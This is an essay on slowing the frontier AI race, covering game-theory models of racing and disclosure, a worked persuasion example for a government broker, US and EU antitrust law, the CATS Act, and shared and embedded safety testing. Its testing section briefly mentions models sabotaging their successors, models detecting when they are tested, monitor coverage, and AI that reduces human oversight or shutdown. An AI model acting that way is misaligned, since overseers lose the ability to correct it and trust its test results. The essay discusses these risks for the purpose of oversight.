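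The participants were volunteers playing for small stakes, and the analysis came after the main predictions had failed. Still, both findings should worry a broker, because telling a lab that it is well behind might make it take more risks, and telling it that a rival has started cutting corners might be worse.

### Reporting on conduct

Each side in the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models picks its safety level once, so it can't respond to what a rival does. Over a longer race, a lab that can see a rival slow down can slow down in return. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good, with a risk of disaster for as long as either continues. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the danger outweighs the gain from getting further ahead. If the news travels too slowly, another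 possible outcome is that neither firm ever stops, which makes disaster certain.

Faster news can nonetheless make things worse if it isn't fast enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm believes there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If the average delay is between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they can't, because each prefers to wait and check that the other has stopped, and every outcome of the model ends in disaster. If the delay is shorter still, a firm is willing to stop first, confident that a rational rival will soon notice. A broker that replaced rumors with quarterly reports might put labs in the middle range.

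In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, firms can slow down and speed up again. They find that no amount of openness sustains restraint when risk is low, while restraint can survive any delay in discovering a firm's hidden progress when risk is high. At intermediate risk, restraint depends on how soon that progress is discovered, and for this case they suggest stationing outside evaluators inside the firms.

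A lab could also promise to be careful and accept a penalty if it breaks the promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study such promises with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies have been doing well. Their model builds on one from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careful developers give up some payoff at every step and move at speed 1, while careless ones give up none and move at speed s > 1. (Here s stands for speed, not safety.) A careless winner loses everything with probability p.

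The model divides races into three zones according to p, the probability that carelessness forfeits the prize. Two careless developers finish s times as fast as two careful ones but keep the prize only with probability 1 − p, so they are better off being careful if s(1 − p) is below 1, which means p > 1 − 1/s. A single developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless chooses care only above a higher threshold, p > 1 − 1/(3s), because carelessness might win it the whole prize. With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, everyone would prefer a careful race, but the developers end up in a careless one.

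Han and colleagues then let players promise each other to be careful. A promise binds only if both make it, and the other player or an institution slows down a player that breaks it. Players that refuse to promise aren't punished. In the middle zone, the most successful strategy is usually to promise, keep the promise if the other player makes one too, and punish cheats. Carelessness becomes much rarer than with punishment alone, particularly when punishing sets the punisher back a lot. If punishment is inefficient, however, some players that promise and then cheat survive.

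In Han and colleagues' model, a careless developer that causes a disaster loses its own winnings and hurts nobody else. When the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, they count it as a success that careless developers can stay out of the agreement and carry on, since society gains from their speed. That conclusion doesn't transfer to catastrophic AI risk. If a lab's accident could kill people who never entered the race, a risk of only 30 percent is no reason to let the lab opt out.

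In these models, labs need to know whether a rival has slowed down or kept its promise. But in the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, the harm comes from labs learning where their rivals stand in the race. A broker that reported only on compliance would avoid much of that harm.

### Telling each lab only part

A broker can know everything and tell each lab something different, or nothing, whereas publication gives every lab the same information. Armstrong and colleagues compare only all-or-nothing disclosure, so their warning about openness doesn't establish what a broker could achieve by disclosing selectively.

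The economist Roger Myerson developed the theory of such go-betweens in the 1980s. In his models, each player reports privately to a mediator, who then privately suggests an action to each. The mediator can advise Lab A to hold back without revealing what it advised Lab B. Myerson showed that anything players could achieve through any system of messages, they could also achieve through a mediator, with every player finding it worthwhile to report honestly and follow the advice. A mediator therefore cannot slow labs in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each lab would ignore any suggestion to be careful.

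In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied a related problem, how far someone with information can sway a rational listener. The speaker commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each situation, and the listener knows the rule and updates its beliefs accordingly. In their best-known example, 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the result of the investigation truthfully but can choose what kind of investigation to run, and the right choice leads to convictions in 60 percent of cases.

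A broker could use the same method. Suppose a trailing lab doesn't know whether a rival is close to a major new capability. If the lab is careful, it loses 10 if a rival is close, because the rival beats it, and nothing otherwise. If it rushes, it loses 4 either way. When the lab puts the probability of a close rival at P, it expects to lose 10P by being careful, so it rushes if P is above 0.4.

Suppose the lab starts out believing there is a 0.5 probability that someone is close. Without a broker, it always rushes. If the broker always tells it the truth, it rushes only when someone really is close, which is half the time.

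Suppose the broker instead follows a different rule. When no rival is close, it says so. When one is close, it gives a warning a third of the time and otherwise says that no one is close. Out of 60 occasions, a rival is close in 30, and the broker gives 10 warnings and 20 false reassurances. In the other 30, it gives true reassurances. Since 20 of the 50 reassurances are false, a lab that hears one puts the probability of a close rival at 20/50, or 0.4, which is just low enough for it to stay careful. The lab rushes only after the 10 warnings, or one time in six.

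| How often the lab rushes | No broker | Full disclosure | Best rule for the broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab starts at 0.5** | Always | 50% | 17% |
| **Lab starts at 0.3** | Never | 30% | Never (the broker stays silent) |

The second row shows how disclosure can backfire. A lab that starts at 0.3 would not rush without disclosure. Full disclosure makes it rush in the 30 percent of cases where the truth is alarming and doesn't change its behavior in the other 70 percent. A broker therefore has to know what the labs already believe, because disclosure can help with a frightened lab but is better withheld from a complacent one.

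The trailing lab gains nothing from the shaded rule. With no broker, it always rushes, for a loss of 4. Under the shaded rule, it rushes one time in six and is beaten one time in three, so its average loss is 0.67 + 3.33 = 4. Full disclosure would halve that to 2. All the benefit of the shaded rule goes to the rivals and the public, who face less rushing. A lab that understood this would ask for full disclosure, and might refuse to hand over its own reports without it.

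Officials could also use this technique to make a lab go faster. If they warn the lab that starts at 0.3 whenever a rival is close, and also in just under two thirds of the cases when no rival is, a warning raises the lab's estimate that a rival is close to slightly above 0.4. The lab would then rush almost three quarters of the time, whereas without the officials it would never have rushed. Whether a broker slows the race or speeds it up therefore depends on what the government wants.

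### Why would anyone believe the broker?

The one-in-six figure holds only if the lab trusts the broker to give a warning in a third of the dangerous cases. But whenever a rival is close, a broker that wants less rushing would prefer to say that nobody is. If it always said that, its reassurances would carry no information, and a lab starting at 0.5 would go back to always rushing. The broker therefore has to commit in advance to giving some warnings that it would rather not give when the time comes.

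A lab would learn only slowly from experience whether the broker had followed the rule. Suppose a new case arises each quarter. A broker that followed the rule would warn the lab about once every six quarters, but it would still go six quarters without a warning a third of the time, and three years without one 11 percent of the time. The lab would therefore struggle for a long time to tell whether the broker had quietly stopped giving warnings. The lab could also count how often reassurances turned out to be false, but the rate would be 40 percent if the broker followed the rule and 50 percent if it cheated, and a dozen cases would be too few to detect that difference.

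A real agency probably would not survive this, because two in five of its reassurances would be false by design. The first lab to lose its position after a false reassurance would complain to Congress, and explaining the mathematics of persuasion at the hearing would not help the agency.

The broker could get the same result more respectably by announcing that it will warn a lab only when a rival is within one month of the new capability. Suppose "close" means within three months, and a third of close rivals are within one month. The lab would hear a warning one time in six, and silence would leave its estimate of the chance that a rival is close at 0.4, as before. The broker would never have said anything false, because it would have told everyone what its coarse measure was. An inspector with access to the files could check afterwards that the broker had given every warning it owed, which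 would be much harder if the rule depended on an official secretly flipping a weighted coin. The broker would still be tempted to stay silent, and each warning would still disclose something about a rival's plans, which raises legal difficulties.

Even this version has little room for error. The broker chose its rule for a lab whose threshold for rushing is 0.4. If the lab loses 3 by rushing and not 4, its threshold is 0.3, and it would rush even after a reassurance that leaves it at 0.4. It would then rush every time, and the broker would have done better by telling the truth. Labs have no reason to reveal their thresholds accurately, and a threshold might change with a new investor or chief executive. A sensible broker would aim well below the threshold it estimates and accept more rushing as a result.

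Labs might also learn what the broker told their rivals. An engineer who changes jobs could reveal that the broker warned one company and not another in the same week. The rule can allow different messages to different labs, but they would look like favoritism.

### Would the labs tell the broker the truth?

Myerson's first condition, that each player finds honesty worthwhile, is as hard to meet as the need for a credible broker. In the example, if the rival is close and says so, there is a one in three chance that the broker gives a warning and the trailing lab rushes. If the rival claims not to be close and the broker believes it, the trailing lab stays careful. Every leader therefore has a reason to understate its progress. If they all do so, the broker has nothing to pass on, and the trailing lab goes back to rushing, which hurts the leaders too.

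Suppose a rushing challenger would do 9 units of damage to the leader. An honest report then does 3 units of damage on average. If the broker has a one in ten chance of catching a lie, the penalty must be above 30, more than three times the damage the leader was trying to avoid. For a company defending a month's advantage, that would far exceed the fines in the state reporting laws. Better detection is the easier remedy. If evaluators inside the lab raised the chance of catching a lie to one in two, a penalty of just over 6 would be enough.

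A lab might instead exaggerate its progress to make rivals give up, as Khrushchev did. A broker that merely passed on such a boast would give it the government's authority, and could start the rush the broker was trying to prevent.

The broker could also make honest reporting less risky for labs by never passing on anything about their positions in the race. If the broker discloses only whether a lab is keeping an agreement, a lab that complies has little to lose from reporting how close it is. But it would then have to give up the persuasive tricks in the example, which depend on telling labs where their rivals are.

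### What can rivals already see?

Labs watch each other's releases closely, so they already know something about their rivals before a broker tells them anything. Anyone can test a public model on the day it appears, but rivals can't test a model that a lab has built and not yet released. In their later model, Fudenberg and Koh treat this delay between building and releasing as the only thing firms hide. If labs released everything promptly, a government that read their reports could add little about their positions in the race, though it might still know their plans.

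Partial leaks are a particular problem for a broker that conceals some close cases. In the earlier example, the lab starts at a 0.5 probability that a rival is close and drops to 0.4 when it hears that nobody is. If it then hears a rumor that is twice as likely to circulate when a rival is close as when none is, the odds of a close rival rise from 2:3 to 4:3, a probability of 0.57, and the lab rushes. To keep the lab from rushing despite such a rumor, the broker could conceal only a third of the close cases. The lab would then rush one time in three, compared with one time in six without rumors and one time in two under full disclosure, so even this weak rumor halves the broker's gain from concealment.

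A release is less likely to undermine reassurance about a lab's conduct, because it reveals little about whether the lab kept its promises while building the model. Rivals might see much the same product whether the lab spent months testing it carefully or skipped the tests.

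## What does antitrust law forbid, and what would a safe harbor allow?

Before a broker can tell a lab that its rivals are keeping an agreement, the law must allow the labs to make one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract" or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that those words can't be applied literally, because every contract restrains somebody. Courts therefore read section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

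Under the rule of reason, the court studies the industry, the agreement and the companies' reasons for making it to decide whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. This takes years, and defendants usually win. Under the per se rule, the court condemns certain agreements without that study, because they almost always hurt customers. Price fixing is the standard example.

### Why a delay looks like a cartel

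Agreements to limit output normally fall under the per se rule too, and an agreement to delay a product looks a lot like one. Suppose three labs would each have released a better model in March, but agree to wait until September. For six months their customers have only the older models, and none of the three labs risks losing customers to another's new model. The labs may be waiting because they fear a catastrophe, and may even lose money by it, but a court applying the per se rule doesn't consider motives.

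Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court listed limits on output alongside price fixing as agreements that courts ordinarily condemn outright. The case could also help the labs a little, because the Court went on to apply the rule of reason instead. It reasoned that football teams can't have a league unless they agree on some things. The labs would struggle to use that argument, since each can make its product without the others.

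The antitrust risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other labs then stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge, but labs that all sign a contract risk per se treatment. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still delay another lab's product. The features that would keep labs to a pause, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an agreement.

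Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. Paying subscribers sued four labs after the labs' leaders endorsed a slowdown on the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Customers who win such a case collect three times their loss. Suppose four labs have 20 million subscribers between them, and a court decides that a six-month delay made each subscription worth $1 less in each of those months. The loss is $120 million, so the labs owe $360 million, and the customers can collect all of it from any one lab. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the Justice Department decides not to. In the clearest cases, the department can prosecute executives, who face up to ten years in prison.

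### Is safety a defense?

The main reason to doubt it is the case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to bid against each other on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued in 1972, the society replied that price competition would push engineers into careless work and endanger the public.

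The trial court never looked into whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't need to. Congress passed the Sherman Act on the assumption that competition improves quality and safety as well as price, so a defendant can't win by arguing that competition is dangerous in its own industry. Stevens called the society's defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." He also rejected an exception for dangerous products, because so many products can kill people, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, that it would practically repeal the act.

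Felstead sees some room to treat AI differently, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from a lab. Nobody can buy protection from another company's runaway model the way they can pay for a safer car. This is a good economic argument for an exception but a weaker legal one, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

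The decision leaves the labs some options. Each may slow down on its own for any reason. Rules that help customers compare products can be legal because they make competition work better, and a common safety test might qualify. Only five of the eight justices who took part joined the section rejecting the safety defense, and two of the others worried that it went too far. The Court also said that an industry can ask Congress for special treatment, and Congress had already exempted farm cooperatives and parts of the insurance business.

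The labs may make that case together, since antitrust law doesn't stop competitors from jointly lobbying the government. If Congress then ordered every lab to stop at some threshold, obeying the order would not be a conspiracy.

### What may rivals tell each other?

Competitors can break the law just by exchanging information. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a customer. The Supreme Court found a violation even though they had not agreed on what to charge, because the exchange tended to steady prices in a market with few large sellers. The Court later explained that such exchanges aren't automatically illegal, and that their legality depends largely on the industry's structure and the kind of information. The risk is highest for secret facts about a named company's current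 or future plans and lowest for averages of old data.

By that standard, a lab can probably tell its rivals how it blocked a trick for extracting bioweapon instructions from a model. Sharing the date of its next training run is much riskier, because the date is secret, concerns the future and would circulate among only a few leading firms.

In the 1990s the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of federal antitrust law, wrote a "safety zone" for hospitals that other industries also relied on as a rough guide. The agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of price or cost data if an outside party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each published figure also had to combine data from at least five companies, with none supplying more than a quarter of the total. Five frontier labs would just meet the minimum, but a lab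 with 40 percent of the group's computing power would exceed the one-quarter limit. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023.

Passing messages through an official doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked each to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each distributor knew the others had received it, and the Supreme Court held that this knowledge, together with what they did next, was enough to show an agreement among them. A broker who sent five labs the same proposed delay would be doing something similar.

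Official encouragement would not protect the labs either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to prop up gasoline prices. The Court answered that even tacit approval by officials gave no immunity, because the companies hadn't used the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. An American broker therefore needs statutory authority, however senior its officials are.

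### Getting permission under existing law

Before acting on a plan, labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe the plan in writing and hand over all the relevant data. The department says its Antitrust Division then generally gives one of three answers: it doesn't presently intend to sue, it declines to state its intentions, or it will sue if the companies go ahead.

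Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) describes the return of these letters in July 2026, after the program was inactive from 2021. The division issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, usually within three to six months, and the law firm suspects that staff shortages will make it slower. A lab worried about a model due next month can't wait that long. A favorable letter also doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, and the division can change its position if the facts change. The division normally publishes the request with its answer, so the procedure suits a proposal for shared testing better than one that reveals training schedules.

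The 1984 National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues them successfully can collect only the actual loss, not three times as much. The government publishes the members' names and the venture's purpose. The act would suit a jointly owned testing laboratory but not a pause, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that the act is little help to researchers who need to share information too quickly to negotiate a formal contract first.

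The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies share information about cyber threats, and help each other deal with them, without violating antitrust law. They don't have to file anything first. Labs can use the act to warn each other about an attempt to steal a model's weights, but it doesn't cover warnings about a model that deceives its developers, or an agreement to train more slowly. The act is temporary, and it lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it.

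Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the closest thing in American law to a statute for brokers. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to the national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. An official then gets the attorney general's approval to consult the companies. A government official chairs the meetings where the companies draft a "voluntary agreement," and a full transcript is kept. Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsoring official must certify that it is necessary, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose.

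Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, civil or criminal, for up to five years. The government can modify or end the agreement at any time. Meetings are open by default, although officials can close them to protect secrets. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to coordinate makers and distributors of medical supplies, and took about three months to get from its first public meeting to a final agreement. Governments have used the section to increase supplies, such as masks or cargo ships. Using it to limit AI would be new, and somebody would surely challenge it in court.

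Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room to work together on safety than the debate about a waiver suggests. He is probably right about shared testing and warnings of attacks. Of these routes, only section 708 offers real protection for a pacing agreement, and it depends on the president wanting such an agreement.

### Europe

Hua and Belfield's early survey, *AI & Antitrust* (2021), concentrated on European law. It examined fourteen forms of cooperation among AI companies, including exchanging information, setting standards, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that got close to artificial general intelligence first. They concluded that careful design could avoid serious legal trouble. Companies with American permission to cooperate could still face penalties in Europe, because the European Commission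 can act against foreign companies whose agreements affect trade in the EU and can fine them up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Hua and Belfield list agreements to limit output among those that are unlawful without proof of any effect. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Hua and Belfield count safety improvements among the benefits, so a lab could at least make a safety argument, which the American engineers could not. The last condition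 is the hardest for a pacing agreement to meet, because a pause works best when every leading lab joins it.

### The CATS Act

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (D-CA) and Jim Banks (R-IN) introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, or CATS Act, which would give labs permission in advance. Representatives Bob Latta (R-OH) and George Whitesides (D-CA) led the bill in the House. The Office of Senator Jim Banks calls it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026).

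The bill covers six risks. An AI system might:

- be stolen, copied, developed or used by a "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantially help someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure;
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee it or shut it down;
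- improve itself, or help other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits a covered nation.

These categories include most of what the labs' leaders say they fear. They leave out unemployment, misinformation and the general worry that society needs time to adapt. Labs that agreed to slow down for those reasons would have no protection.

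The exemption has two parts. The first lets companies share information and assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and only to deal with that risk. It requires no notice, so an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw could call a counterpart at another lab the same day. A company that receives information must have reasonable internal controls against using it for anything else, such as planning a product launch.

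The second part covers pacing agreements, in which companies may agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI if their only purpose is to reduce covered risks. Before they start, they must send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They can start as soon as they have sent it, because the bill doesn't require a reply or a waiting period. The bill also doesn't limit how long an agreement can last.

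Banks' office describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting price fixing, market allocation and boycotts. In the bill's text, that prohibition applies only to the first part, on sharing information. Labs that used a delay as a pretext for fixing prices would still lose their protection, because fixing prices isn't a way of reducing covered risks. The drafters may have deliberately left the second part out of the prohibition, since a plaintiff could describe almost any joint delay as a boycott or a division of the market.

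If someone sues, the labs must prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. They can meet this test even if an insubstantial part of the action served other purposes. Suppose a four-month delay reduces a covered risk and also saves each lab $2 billion in computing costs. The saving alone doesn't disqualify the agreement, because the test concerns purpose, but an email from a finance director welcoming the break could badly damage the labs' defense by suggesting that they also meant to save money. The labs would have to hand over such emails before they could win, so the bill improves their chances in court but doesn't spare them the expense of a lawsuit.

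The bill exempts the notice from public-records requests and requires the government to withhold it from the public. A plaintiff might still be able to obtain the labs' own copies, and labs that rely on the antitrust exemption will have to prove they sent the notice.

The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement that violates antitrust law. In such a suit, the exemption doesn't protect the labs if they fail to prove their purpose, or if the attorney general shows that the agreement is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. The second ground applies only in these suits, so a subscriber seeking damages couldn't use it.

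A month earlier, Latta had offered similar language as an amendment to the annual defense bill, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The two texts share the burden of proof and the secrecy of the notice, but differ in several ways that matter to a broker:

| | Latta amendment, June | CATS Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| **Protected conduct on delays** | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay | Coordinating, and entering into agreements, to delay |
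| **Who receives the notice** | Attorney general and FTC | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| **How the government can attack the exemption** | Either agency determines that the labs are in bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive | The labs fail to prove their purpose, or the attorney general shows that overall risk would probably rise |
| **Self-improving AI** | Covered if it creates a "reasonable" risk of another listed harm | Covered if it creates a "substantial" risk of one |

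The June wording protected the conversation more clearly than any resulting agreement. It also gave officials more power, because an agency's determination would remove the whole exemption, apparently including its protection against private suits for triple damages. Under the July text, the attorney general has to persuade a judge, and if the attorney general wins on the ground of overall risk, the judge can only issue an injunction.

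### What the government could do with the notice

The notice required by the CATS Act is a confidential report. Suppose three labs tell the Antitrust Division that none of them will start a training run above a certain size before June, because their current models are already doing too much AI research on their own. The division would learn roughly how advanced each lab's models are and what risks worry it. It would also learn about the labs' training plans, which the state reporting laws don't require them to disclose. But only labs that want to cooperate would send a notice, and the bill doesn't require them to update it or to report whether they are keeping the agreement.

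The government may use the notice, and anything derived from it that would reveal its substance, only to seek an injunction. The division could presumably ask CAISI's experts whether the risk was real before deciding to sue. But on a plain reading, it could not pass the notice to CAISI to help plan next year's tests, and the White House could not use the notice to persuade a fourth lab to join.

The bill therefore gives the government no power to set the pace. No official can approve the delay, extend it or punish a lab that breaks it. If one of the three labs starts training in April, the bill does not help the other two. The labs could make promises, but the bill would not change the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. An attorney general could threaten to sue and then settle in exchange for better terms, such as independent inspection. But since the lawsuit could only end the delay, threatening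 it is a poor way to make labs go slower. Section 708 gives officials much more control, because they chair the negotiations and can modify the result.

The bill's text does not mention CAISI, but the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) names it as one of several bodies through which labs could coordinate, alongside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The labs would be allowed to use a broker but could also coordinate without one.

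A slowdown that helped China might also lose its protection. As worded, the first covered risk includes the development of dangerous AI by a covered nation, whether or not the nation stole it from an American lab. An attorney general could argue that a joint pause increases covered risks overall by giving Chinese labs time to catch up.

The labs would have two good replies. First, the development must threaten national security significantly, so a Chinese company releasing a better chatbot isn't enough. Second, the attorney general must show an overall increase in risk, which means counting the risks that the pause reduces.

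The bill gives no method for adding up the risks. Suppose a pause cuts the chance of losing control of an American model from 4 to 2 percent, but raises the chance of a serious threat from a covered nation's AI from 10 to 13 percent. If both outcomes are equally bad, the total rises from 14 to 15 and the pause fails the test. If losing control is ten times as bad, the weighted total falls from 50 to 33 and the pause passes. A judge would have to choose the weights, and judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. An administration concerned mainly about China would have a fair chance of stopping a pause, and labs negotiating one would know that.

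Delays in release are safer than delays in training under this test. Foreign labs can train their own models on an American model's answers, a technique called distillation, but only if they have access to that model. Just Security describes a joint limit on early access as a way to slow Chinese labs and possibly rebuild part of the American lead. The bill therefore best protects a kind of slowdown that could leave the race between firms running and help the United States in its race with other countries.

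### Guidance or an exemption?

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a panel of antitrust experts' views on how the law should treat labs that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed an exemption from Congress but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One recalled that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. (In 1969 the Justice Department accused car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls.) Another preferred to regulate AI directly, because the major developers had shown that safety was not their motive.

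The Chamber's survey is weak evidence of what the profession thinks, because it quoted experts anonymously and didn't count them. It also offered "an exemption or guidance" as a single option, so the experts had to explain which one they meant. Their reasons are more useful: they said that Congress would find it hard to write a sensible rule for a technology that changes this fast, and that agencies can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law.

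In late 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors, without replacing them. They were working on new ones in mid-2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) was among those asking for a section on AI safety and security.

Just Security argues that uncertainty about antitrust law is preventing useful cooperation now. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been very cautious even in discussing how to detect distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. They avoided the subject even though all of them would gain from stopping distillation. The writers, who helped develop the bill, concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep the labs from cooperating.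 A company that doesn't want to cooperate can use antitrust law as an excuse.

Supporters of a safe harbor find their best evidence in cybersecurity. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act twenty months later. A Just Security article accepts that the act may not have changed what was legal very much, but argues that it made companies far more certain of what the law allowed.

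The experts who favor guidance have the better argument on sharing information about dangers, because most such sharing is probably legal already and a clear statement from the agencies would reassure many company lawyers. Guidance can't offer the same reassurance about a pacing agreement, because it doesn't bind the states or the subscribers who might sue, and it can't overrule the engineers' case. One of the Chamber's own experts warned that the decision may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

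The labs can find out what guidance would allow by sending the Justice Department a concrete plan. In September a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

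## How would shared testing and a pacing agreement work?

Any plan the labs sent to the Justice Department would probably begin with testing, because comparing safety tests carries less legal risk than agreeing to a delay. Labs also can't base a delay on the level of danger until someone has measured it.

### Who tests, and who sees the results

Government testers can give rival companies' models the same tests. CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart did this with OpenAI's o1 model before its full release in December 2024. They found that o1 solved 45 percent of 40 hacking challenges. The older models they compared it with included Anthropic's, and the best of them solved 35 percent. Because the testers published their results, the two companies could see the direct comparison as well as officials could.

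The labs could have refused that test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal to require a CAISI test before release. It pointed out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a lab could go ahead if the agency missed a deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing and tools, and a lab would benefit from answering the testers' questions slowly.

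Labs can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The tests exposed faults that companies have no commercial reason to advertise. But the labs published the results in late August, about three weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-5, which the exercise did not include. Neither lab learned what the other was building, and the government saw only the published results.

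The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, publishes guidance on how to design and report tests. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This helps labs that want to be careful, but it doesn't give government officials access to the models or require any lab to slow down after a warning.

Outside testers have usually seen models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model still inside the lab might sabotage its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

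An embedded evaluator works inside the lab with roughly an employee's access. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this lets evaluators observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. In October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR will publish its assessments, although Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. The companies that signed the White House accord also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but the accord is voluntary.

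Anthropic thinks evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess, but money could still compromise them. Anthropic and its consulting partner Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up this kind of evaluation, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to pay for evaluation, what evaluators may see or how they should report.

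Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Unlike a bank supervisor, METR doesn't work for the state, so a broker would learn no more from it than the public does unless the labs agreed to let METR report to the broker.

| Kind of testing | What the government learns | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Government tests** | Comparable results for the models labs hand over | Whatever the government publishes |
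| **Labs test each other** | Whatever the labs publish | Faults in released models, and something about the other lab's methods |
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Little, unless members pass it on | Threats and dangerous capabilities that other members report |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Potentially almost everything, but only if they report to it | Published findings, after redaction |

### What a common test does to the race

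A shared test can remove one reason for labs to shorten their testing. Suppose Lab A wants to test a new model for eight weeks and Lab B would test for two. If they finish training on the same day, Lab A will launch six weeks after Lab B, so it will be tempted to test for only two weeks as well. If both must go through the same eight-week test, neither can launch first by testing less.

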